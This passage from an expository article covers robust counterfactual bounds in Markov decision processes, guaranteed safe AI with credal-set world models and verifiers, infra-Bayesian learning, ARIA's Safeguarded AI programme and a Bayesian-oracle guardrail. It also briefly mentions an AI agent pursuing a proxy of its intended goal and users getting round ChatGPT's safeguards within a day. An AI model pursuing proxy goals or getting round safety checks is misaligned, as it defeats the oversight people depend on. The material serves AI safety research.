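*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the range of answers instead. It starts from canonical causal models, like the one with 16 types of patient in the cholesterol trial, but here each type specifies the next state for every combination of state and action. Even for a robot on a 4-by-4 grid with four possible moves, there are 16⁶⁴ types, or about 10⁷⁷, too many for any computer to list. The paper proves that short formulas still give the range, provided that no unrecorded factor influences both the actions and the outcomes.

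Let p be the probability of the recorded next state under the actual action. Let q be the probability of some next state under a different action. Given what happened, the probability r that the different action would have led to that state satisfies

max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) ≤ r ≤ min(1, q/p)

The recorded event happens in a share p of cases, and the alternative outcome would happen in a share q. The share of cases in which both hold is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. Dividing these bounds by p gives bounds on how often the alternative outcome would happen among cases in which the recorded event happened.

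For an alternative outcome with an ordinary probability of 0.5, the formula gives these ranges.

| Probability of the recorded event | Range for the alternative outcome | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

We learn little about a patient from an event that was almost certain to happen, so the answer stays close to 0.5. We could learn much more from a more surprising event, but we can't determine what from the data.

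This is awkward, because people usually ask such questions after something unexpected has gone wrong. The range can still be useful if the alternative was much safer. Suppose a patient died under a treatment that kills 5% of similar patients, and another treatment kills 1%. Then p is 0.05 and q, the chance of surviving the other treatment, is 0.99, so the formula gives at least an 80% probability that she would have survived. If the other treatment kills 4%, the lower bound is only 20%. The bound shows that she would more likely than not have survived, as a court might require, only if the other treatment has less than half the risk.

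### Two assumptions about hidden causes

Lally and colleagues narrow the ranges with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, from Oberst and Sontag, under which a patient would have switched to a different outcome only if the other action multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. In the four-outcome example, the other action leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged and lowers that of outcome 3, so stability rules out the program in which the patient switches from 2 to 3.

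Stability is a strong assumption when there are only two outcomes, even though it seems reasonable. Oberst and Sontag prove that in that case it implies that an action with an equal or better average result never does worse for anyone. In the product experiment, assuming stability would mean assuming that the change harmed nobody.

The other assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is that under a different action, a state that occurred would be no less likely than usual, and a state that could have occurred but didn't would be no more likely than usual.

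The paper's three-state example shows how much this can matter. A system in state 0 moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and this time it moved to state 1. Where would it have gone if it had started instead in state 1, which leads only to states 0 and 2?

| Next state | Ordinary probability | No assumptions | Gumbel-max | Stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
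| 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Stability alone allows both probabilities to be anywhere from 0 to 1. But states 0 and 2 were both possible on the recorded occasion and neither occurred, so monotonicity limits their probabilities to at most 0.4 and 0.6. The two must add up to 1, so they equal these limits. Lally and colleagues argue that this is sensible because seeing state 1 gives no information about which of the other two was more likely. Gumbel-max violates monotonicity here because it raises the probability of state 2 to 0.65.

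Monotonicity could fail with the same numbers. Suppose state 1 is full recovery, state 2 is partial recovery and state 0 is death, and the alternative treatment never brings full recovery. A patient who recovered fully under the actual treatment is probably tougher than average, so her chance of partial recovery under the alternative was probably above 60%. Monotonicity rules this out, so the resulting zero-width range would miss the true value. If an expert doubts the assumptions, users can drop monotonicity alone or both assumptions, and Lally and colleagues give formulas for each case.

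### Planning for the worst case

Applying the formulas to every step of a recorded path produces an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability is a range. Lally and colleagues then look for the policy with the best worst case, using a method called robust value iteration. It works backwards from the last step:

V(s, t) = max over actions a of min over allowed P of [ R(s, a) + average of V(s′, t + 1) under P ]

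Here V(s, t) is the value of state s at step t, R is the reward and s′ is the next state. For each action, the software puts as much probability on the worst next states as the ranges allow. It then chooses the action with the highest resulting value.

Suppose an action leads to discharge, worth 1,000, or death, worth −1,000, and each ordinarily has a probability of 0.5. The action's worst-case value is about −53 if the recorded event had a probability of 0.95, −250 if it had a probability of 0.8, and −1,000 if it had a probability of 0.5.

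Lally and colleagues prove that, if the ordinary transition probabilities are known, every combination of probabilities within the ranges belongs to some compatible causal model. The worst case is therefore possible under a single model and doesn't depend on combining incompatible ones.

The resulting policy applies to a past patient, and it can differ from the best policy for the next one. In another of the paper's examples, an action that is best on average leaves the system in the worst state 10% of the time. When that happens, repeating the action in the same circumstances would have failed again, whereas a different action would have reached a better state with a probability of at least 0.2. The original action is still the better choice next time, even though the different one is better in hindsight.

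### Results on five simulated tasks

Lally and colleagues tested the method on the sepsis simulator and four other tasks. Two of these are versions of GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid to reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous square. The agent moves in the intended direction 90% of the time in one version and 40% in the other. Frozen Lake is a similar grid with holes. In Aircraft, the agent changes a plane's altitude to avoid a collision. The table gives the average width of the ranges.

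| Task | No assumptions | Stability only | Stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 90% reliable moves | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| GridWorld, 40% reliable moves | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

The amount of chance in the task affects the width far more than the assumptions do. Lally and colleagues take this as evidence that the assumptions don't exclude too many models. However, their averages omit every transition whose upper bound is zero, and stability works by setting some upper bounds to zero, so the table may understate how much the assumptions exclude.

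To compare policies, they took 100 recorded paths per task and calculated each policy's value under the least favourable compatible model. The next table gives the average of these values and the time needed to build the counterfactual process for one path.

| Task | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy | Seconds, ranges | Seconds, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 90% | 346 | 304 | 0.26 | 56 |
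| GridWorld, 40% | −81 | −230 | 0.34 | 55 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 | 688 | 2,940 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 2.6 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 | 7.0 | 74 |

The robust policy was certain to do best in this comparison because it is defined as the policy with the best worst case. The size of the gap is more informative, and for sepsis it is large. Dropping both assumptions barely changes the robust policy's worst case in most tasks. On a separate sample of paths, the worst case fell from 1,640 to 1,630 for sepsis, but from −104 to −187 for Aircraft. The method is also 4 to 251 times faster because it evaluates formulas instead of drawing random numbers.

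When a simulated sepsis patient had died, the more cautious robust policy did worse on average than the Gumbel-max policy, though neither reliably improved on what had happened. The robust policy also tends to repeat the recorded actions when it can't guarantee a better result. Repeating them would have led to the same states, so their value is certain, much like that of the existing risk score in Dane County.

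One result reported by Lally and colleagues conflicts with their text. For three recorded paths per task, they sampled 200 compatible models, simulated 10,000 paths in each and noted the lowest total reward. They write that the robust policy's lowest total is never below that of Gumbel-max, but for a slightly suboptimal sepsis path they report −5,980 for the robust policy and 8,000 for Gumbel-max. The same figures appear in the 2025 preprint and the conference version (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026). A missing minus sign before the 8,000 would explain the conflict and fit their description of the robust policy's worst path as the better one in this case. Neither version confirms this, so the claim remains in doubt for that path.

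### Longer paths and estimated probabilities

Small uncertainties at each step can become large over a whole path. Suppose that at each step the recorded event had a probability of 0.9 and the alternative action ordinarily succeeds 90% of the time. Without further assumptions, the chance that the alternative would have succeeded is between 0.89 and 1 at any one step, and between 0.31 and 1 for ten steps in a row. If both probabilities are 0.8, the range for ten steps is 0.06 to 1. Lally and colleagues give this widening as their reason for adding assumptions, but a wrong assumption can also do more damage when it applies at every step.

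Their original method requires exact transition probabilities, which a hospital would not have. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) replace each probability with a confidence interval estimated from recorded paths. For example, if p is between 0.75 and 0.85 and q is between 0.45 and 0.55, the range for the alternative outcome widens from 0.375–0.625 to 0.27–0.73.

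More data removes only part of this uncertainty. In the more reliable GridWorld, the true average value of one policy is 333. With 10,000 recorded paths, the bounds on its counterfactual value averaged 183 and 398. With a million paths they averaged 241 and 389, and with exact probabilities they would still have averaged 249 and 387. If stability and monotonicity hold and the estimated intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges are valid with at least 90% confidence. These ranges can include combinations that match no single causal model, so the guarantee is valid but more cautious than necessary.

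The follow-up also finds the smallest number of changed actions that would guarantee a given result. In one GridWorld path that ended in the fire, changing one action kept most counterfactual paths out of the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% reached it. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were necessary. This kind of analysis would be useful to a hospital reviewing a death, because it identifies particular decisions. However, the guarantee covers the expected result, so it would not prove that this patient would have lived.

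All these results also assume that the random factors at one step are independent of those at the next, which is true in the simulator. But a real patient might have an unrecorded weakness that makes her respond badly repeatedly, and her doctors might notice it and choose treatments accordingly. Lally and colleagues leave unobserved confounding to future work, so their sepsis results don't yet support guarantees about real patients.

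### Predicting an AI agent from its past behaviour

A similar problem arises when a developer has watched an AI agent in one environment and wants to guarantee that it will avoid a dangerous action in another. The agent's choice depends on what it expects each action to do in the new environment, and many expectations could explain its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives what the developer can prove.

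The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The agent must also be grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts the results of every action in the original environment. The developer must have data on the results of every action and be able to measure the utility the agent pursues.

Suppose the new environment fixes some variable Z at the value z, and utility is simply success or failure. If the agent has no other information about the case, the main theorem says that the developer can rule out action b exactly when some other action a satisfies

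P(Z = z and success, under a) > P(Z = z and success, under b) + P(Z ≠ z, under b)

All these probabilities come from the original environment. The left side is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from a, and the right side is the highest it could expect from b. Only cases in which Z already equalled z show what would happen in the new environment, so the theorem counts the rest as failures for a and successes for b. Manski's no-assumption bounds for Utah treated missing outcomes the same way. The full theorem also covers agents that get more information before they choose.

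In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, A works for half and B works for all. The developer wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

The AI could expect a success rate anywhere from 20% to 80% for A and from 40% to 100% for B, so A could be better even though B looks like the obvious choice. The paper constructs two causal models that both reproduce the original data. In one, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so an AI with that model would choose A. With the same success rates among patients with good blood pressure, the developer could rule out A only if more than two-thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure.

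Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. In the example, B's expected advantage over A could be as low as −0.4. If the AI's predictions can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation (a measure of the distance between distributions), the minimum falls to −0.55. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also considers an AI that pursues a proxy for the intended goal. If the proxy counts at least 90% of true successes as successes, the minimum is −0.64. If nothing connects the proxy to the goal, the minimum is −1 and the bound is vacuous.

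The developer can narrow the range by watching the agent in several environments, each with different variables held fixed. But if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, the developer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any action.

The same approach shows the limits of what a developer can learn about the agent's view of harm. Across all the original patients, A works for 40% and B for 60%, so the agent could believe that choosing B over A harms nobody, or that it harms as many as 40% of patients. For a counterfactual measure of fairness, which asks whether a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, the range always has width 1 and includes zero. A developer can therefore never establish from behaviour alone that the agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

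The negative results should also hold for real systems, because an agent that is less rational or less well informed than the theorem assumes would be no easier to predict. A proof that an agent will avoid a dangerous action is more fragile because it needs all the assumptions, including one about the agent's real goal, which the developer may be unable to confirm from behaviour. The paper cites these limits as a reason to design an AI's world model deliberately, or infer what it contains, so that developers don't have to rely on behaviour alone.

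## Sets of probability distributions in the guaranteed safe AI proposal

If an AI's past behaviour cannot show what it will do in a new environment, a developer can build a separate model of the world and check the AI's plans against it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes this for AI systems whose failures could be disastrous. It argues that testing alone cannot support a strong guarantee, because testers miss things. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT's underlying model, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release.

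The world model in the guaranteed safe AI proposal can return a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, when nobody can justify a single distribution. An event can then have more than one probability, and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model describes what the AI's actions would do, the safety specification states which results are acceptable, and the verifier checks the AI against the specification and produces evidence that outsiders can audit. The verifier can treat the AI as a black box.

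An appendix defines the components mathematically:

- The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- The specification ψ gives a number between 0 and 1 for each policy π and world model m.
- The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer falls in a permitted set. Suppose ψ is the highest accident probability under any distribution in the model, and the limit is 0.001. The system passes if the verifier's answer is that ψ lies between 0.0002 and 0.0008, but not if the answer is that ψ lies between 0.0002 and 0.003.

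The verifier's range comes from unfinished computation, so a faster computer can narrow it. More computation does not shrink the credal set, because the set reflects what nobody knows about the world. Since ψ has to be a single number, whoever writes the specification also decides how to summarise the credal set, and a guarantee requires summarising it by its worst case.

The appendix appears to contain a misprint. It requires that, when a verifier improves its answer over time, each earlier set lie inside the later ones, so the range could only grow. A valid bound should shrink as it becomes more accurate.

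Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
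| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 resembles Manski's no-assumption bounds. A wrong model cannot invalidate a guarantee at this level, but few useful claims about people hold in every possible world. A developer can mix levels, for example by using a strict model for a car's sensors and a looser one for the people around it.

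People are the hardest part to model, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be a human-level AI, and probably one that nobody could interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues instead suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each of them. This also protects against people adapting. If drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, a record of a million safe miles no longer applies, but a proof that covered aggressive driving still does.

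### Checking a robot's plan

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language for calculations with credal sets. In its main example, a robot starts at one point and has to pass through a second to reach a third, where it stays. Each attempted move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, which can differ from move to move.

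Suppose the three points are the near side, the middle and the far side of a road. The specification is that the robot must have at most a 30% chance of ending up in the middle. With two moves, it does so if exactly one succeeds:

P(middle) = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

This is linear in each probability when the other is held fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur when each probability is at one end of its range. The verifier therefore has only four cases to check. The highest value is 0.48, when both probabilities are 0.6. Adding a third move gives eight cases.

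| Plan | Reaches the far side | Ends in the middle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the near side | 0 | 0 | pass |
| Two moves | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.18 to 0.48 | fail |
| Three moves | 0.65 to 0.97 | 0.03 to 0.29 | pass |

The two-move plan fails even though its true risk may be as low as 18%. Staying put passes because the specification does not require a plan to be useful.

The number of cases doubles with each additional unknown probability, so Liell-Cock and Staton also offer two faster methods. Interval arithmetic gives bounds that are always valid but sometimes too wide. Gradient search looks for the worst case in small steps, but it does not prove that nothing worse exists.

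The paper's demonstration of gradient search shows why a verifier's results should be checked independently. In this version, the robot moves forward with probability 0.5 to 0.8, and if it doesn't, it moves back with probability 0 to 0.2. It scores 10 for ending on the far side and −10 for ending in the middle. The paper reports a lowest expected score of 4.5 after two moves. But if the robot moves forward half the time and never back, it reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and stops in the middle with probability 0.5, which gives an expected score of −2.5. The highest expected score across all 16 cases is about 3.5, so 4.5 is outside the possible range.

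### Harm in the specification

Another appendix suggests a definition of harm that a specification could use. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of wellbeing and at least one other action would have led to a better outcome. Richens and colleagues instead compare the outcome with what a default action would have produced.

The two definitions can disagree. In the earlier example of a mild and a risky treatment, the mild one harmed nobody by Richens and colleagues' definition. But suppose survival is the default level, and a patient who died after the mild treatment would have lived on the risky one. The mild treatment then harmed her by the appendix's definition. A developer who used this definition would be promising to avoid every death that some other available action would have prevented, which is much harder than promising not to make anyone worse off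 than before. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that putting it into a complex world model would be challenging.

There is also a gap between the two appendices, because the formal world model gives only the probability of each next state. Even a perfect model with no credal set therefore leaves a range of possible values for counterfactual harm, as in the sepsis simulations. For a guarantee, ψ could be defined as the largest fraction harmed under any compatible causal model, which requires no change to the formal definition.

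### When the world model is wrong

A proof about a model says nothing about the world if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and the policy provably meets the specification for n steps according to the model, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

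| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only a 37% guarantee over 1,000 steps. A 99% guarantee would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. The true probability of staying safe may be much higher, because the formula treats every modelling error as a violation and most errors are probably harmless.

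The formula also depends on how errors at different steps are related. It holds if the chance of an error is at most e at each step *given that there has been no error so far*. Knowing only the overall error rate at each step is not enough. Suppose every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, equally likely to come at any step. The error rate at each step is 0.001, but the probability of an error-free run is 0, not the 0.37 that the formula gives. If instead one run in a thousand had an error at every step and the rest had none, the probability would be 0.999.

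Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. An error rate of 0.001 per step gives a 99% guarantee over ten steps, but this falls to 37% over a hundred such periods in a row unless something catches the errors in between. To catch them, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong and hands control to a backup system. The backup must be safe too, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't simply be switched off.

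The formula also takes e, the probability that the model is wrong, as given. In a new situation, e may be as hard to estimate as anything in the model. Widening the credal set makes an error less likely, but the verifier then has to consider more distributions under which the policy could fail.

### Lower and upper probabilities

The theory behind credal sets is older than the AI proposal. In a 1980 book, the philosopher Isaac Levi used sets of probability functions to represent beliefs, and the statistician Peter Walley published a standard account of imprecise probability in 1991. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability that an event happens is 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't.

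The usual example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while green and blue each range from 0 to 2/3. Most people would rather bet on red than on either other colour. No single distribution can justify this preference, because green and blue would both need probabilities below 1/3, and together they must make 2/3. Comparing lower probabilities can justify it, because the lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for each of the other colours.

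A credal set contains more information than a list of probability ranges. Liell-Cock and Staton compare two programs that toss a fair coin and then make a second random choice, whose probability of success is unknown. If the second choice succeeds, the result is red. If it fails, the result is green after heads and blue after tails. In the first program the unknown probability is the same after heads and tails, and in the second it can differ. Both programs give a range of 0 to 1 for red and 0 to 0.5 for green and for blue. But a bet that wins £1 on green and loses £1 on blue has an expected value of zero in the first program, because green and blue are equally likely, and anywhere from −50p to 50p in the second. A developer who publishes only the range for each event may therefore be discarding information needed for a guarantee.

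### When learning a fact widens the range

With credal sets, we can become less sure of something whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation. With a single distribution, some possible evidence can make us less sure, but not all of it can.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides it, then tosses a second coin that lands heads with an unknown probability q. The probability that the fair coin shows heads is 0.5. She now tells us that the two coins match. They both show heads with probability 0.5q and both show tails with probability 0.5(1 − q), so

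P(fair coin is heads, given a match) = 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

If q could be anything from 0 to 1, so could this probability. If she had said that the coins differ, the probability would have been 1 − q, which has the same range. So whatever she says, a precise 0.5 becomes a vacuous bound. If we knew that q was between 0.4 and 0.6, the 0.5 would widen only to that interval.

This can make a cautious decision maker change her mind for no good reason. Suppose a ticket costs 45p and pays £1 if the fair coin shows heads. Before hearing whether the coins match, she expects to gain 5p. Afterwards, in the worst case she is certain to lose her 45p, so she refuses the ticket. She knows in advance that she will refuse, and would do better not to hear whether the coins match.

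An AI that recalculates its worst case after each sensor reading could behave in the same way. It might pass verification before deployment and then abandon the verified plan after a reading, whatever the reading shows. A developer who gives a guarantee over a credal set should therefore state whether the limit applies only to the risk of the whole plan, as assessed at the start, or also to the risk that remains after each observation.

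### Infra-Bayesianism

Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of probability distributions. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible worlds and shifts probability towards those that predict well. The usual guarantees for such a learner require realizability, the assumption that the true world is on the list. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this assumption unrealistic because the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it.

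Their hypotheses describe only part of the world. For each action, a hypothesis gives a convex set of distributions over what the agent might observe (convex means that the set includes every mixture of its members). In each round, the actual distribution can be any member of the set, and it may depend on the agent's past behaviour. A household robot's hypothesis could give precise probabilities for how objects move but only a set of distributions for what people do. A hypothesis is true as long as the actual distribution is always in its set, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

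The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward over the set. Regret measures how far it falls short of the best worst-case value that a true hypothesis M offers:

regret over T rounds = largest possible value of [T × best worst-case reward under M − total expected reward]

Here "largest possible" covers every way nature could behave that is consistent with M. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a robot's deliveries by the corridor succeed at least 80% of the time whatever people do, and under another, its deliveries by the lift succeed at least 70% of the time whatever people do. If both hypotheses are true, a robot with low regret will eventually succeed in nearly 80% of its deliveries or more, even though neither hypothesis predicts how people will behave.

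Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this for repeated choices among a set of options, where the agent doesn't know which credal set belongs to which option. The agent is in effect playing a game against an opponent who picks the distributions, and Kosoy proves limits on regret for certain families of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to tasks with several steps. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, they prove that regret grows no faster than

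H√(S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. With 100 times as many episodes, the new limit on the average shortfall is ten times smaller, while the old one would be about 4.6 times smaller. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its dependence on T.

A learning guarantee of this kind does not rule out early mistakes, since it limits only the total. It also gives little protection against permanent damage. If one bad action could break the robot for good, a true hypothesis has to allow for a broken robot in every later round, so the worst-case reward under that hypothesis falls to that of a broken robot.

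Infra-Bayesianism also has a remedy for the ticket problem. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent doesn't discard the value its plan would have had there. It keeps that value as a fixed amount, called an offset, for each distribution in the set. Before anyone says whether the coins match, buying the ticket in both cases is worth, in pence,

(50q − 22.5) if they match + (50(1 − q) − 22.5) if they differ = 5

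After hearing that they match, the agent keeps the second term as the offset. Buying is still worth 5p for every q. Refusing leaves only the offset, which could be as low as −22.5p, so the agent buys the ticket as planned. Keeping the offset makes the agent's behaviour consistent, but the chance of heads at that moment still ranges from 0 to 1.

### The first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). In one test, it chooses repeatedly between two options. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The agent always takes the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if the first option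 had paid more for a long time, because an opponent could be raising that option's probability to lure the agent and then lower it after the switch. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who considered every combination of probabilities equally likely would make the same choice.

In another test, one option gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the 70% option also carries a small chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for whichever kind of world is worse, without assigning a probability to either.

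| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong starting belief, but no better than one with the right belief. In safe worlds, its caution led it to take the worse option in 99 rounds, each of which added 0.4 to its regret, for a total of 39.6.

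The comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The regret figures imply that the trap causes a catastrophe about once in 100 tries. At that rate, a Bayesian would avoid the higher-reward option if she thought there was more than a 4% chance that the world was risky, so only a Bayesian who is very confident that the world is safe falls into the trap. The risky world was also among the possibilities the infra-Bayesian agent considered. The test therefore shows the value of planning for the worst listed case, but not whether the agent can cope with a world it has only partly described, which is what the theory is meant for.

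Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The agent chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy, but it was given the accuracy and the payoffs, so it had nothing to learn. Such problems matter for guarantees because people respond to what they expect an AI to do, as drivers do around autonomous cars. So far the agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and its regret grows in proportion to time, so its average performance does not approach the best possible.

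### A set wide enough to be safe

A sceptic could still object that a credal set wide enough to contain the truth will be too wide to certify anything. In the example of the robot crossing the road, the three-move plan passes if each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If the range is 0.5 to 0.95, the chance of ending in the middle could be 37.5%, and the plan fails. If the range is 0 to 1, the bound is vacuous and only staying put passes. Similarly, a car that must allow for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment can never drive past one at speed.

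A closely related objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This avoids overstating safety, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use, as sceptics argue. A failed certificate is still useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow a system, because it leaves the developer responsible for narrowing the set with evidence.

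They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge might be contained in a neural network that nobody can audit. A plan also requires accurate knowledge only of the things it depends on, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

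*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lastly replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a stated set of distributions to an unstated one, but it does not show that any set is both wide enough to be credible and narrow enough to permit useful work. Whether such a set exists probably depends on the application, and one way to find out is to try to construct one.

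### What ARIA has built

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying since 2024 to put the guaranteed safe AI proposal into practice through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

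In late 2025, the programme cancelled its plan to spend £18 million training AI systems to use its tools, and moved the money to the verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser.

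Credal sets are still part of the plan. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, calls for a modelling language that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be given a single probability. Her example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

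Such a comparison can make a wide set usable. Suppose the chance of a blackout if an AI does nothing is between 1% and 10%, and the AI's plan adds 0.1 percentage points in every model. The chance under the plan is then between 1.1% and 10.1%, but the increase is exactly 0.1 points. However, the phrase could also refer to harm to individuals. In that case the uncertainty does not cancel, because the two rates are compatible with a range of values for the fraction harmed.

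The theoretical work is partly finished. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's project on learning theory as closed and Staton's on probability as active. This work is meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann counts imprecise probabilistic models among the goals the programme has not yet reached. She suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness for scientific models whose causal structure is uncertain, such as those used in epidemiology.

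In late 2026 the programme's applied work is mainly in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including one to contain AI agents and one to protect code on millions of Android devices. A further funding call, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for verified software components, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page. Some earlier projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue. The programme ends in 2027. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

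Much of the sceptic's objection does not apply to cybersecurity. A proof about a program can cover every possible input, the widest possible set, and still be informative because the code determines how the program responds. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. No comparable code determines how patients, drivers or job seekers respond to an AI, so success with software would not show that the same approach can limit harm to them.

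## A guardrail that trusts the most cautious plausible theory

A single far-fetched distribution in a credal set can make a plan fail verification. A developer could instead weigh theories of the world by how well they explain the data and ignore the least plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to bound the probability that an AI's next action causes harm. In a guaranteed safe AI system, the verifier could be a guardrail that checks this bound just before the AI takes each action and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

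The argument starts with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is 5.9%, which may look acceptable, but if the tenth member is right, the true risk is 50%. If the committee always uses its highest estimate, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate, whoever is right.

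Some theories are more plausible than others. Bayesian statistics gives each theory a prior probability before any data arrive, then multiplies it by the probability of the data under that theory. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the theories' posterior probabilities. The guardrail needs a rule for when a theory is implausible enough to ignore.

### Data from a fixed source

The simpler of the two bounds assumes that observations are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. It also assumes that the AI's list of theories is countable, that the list includes the true theory with a prior above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of data. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate.

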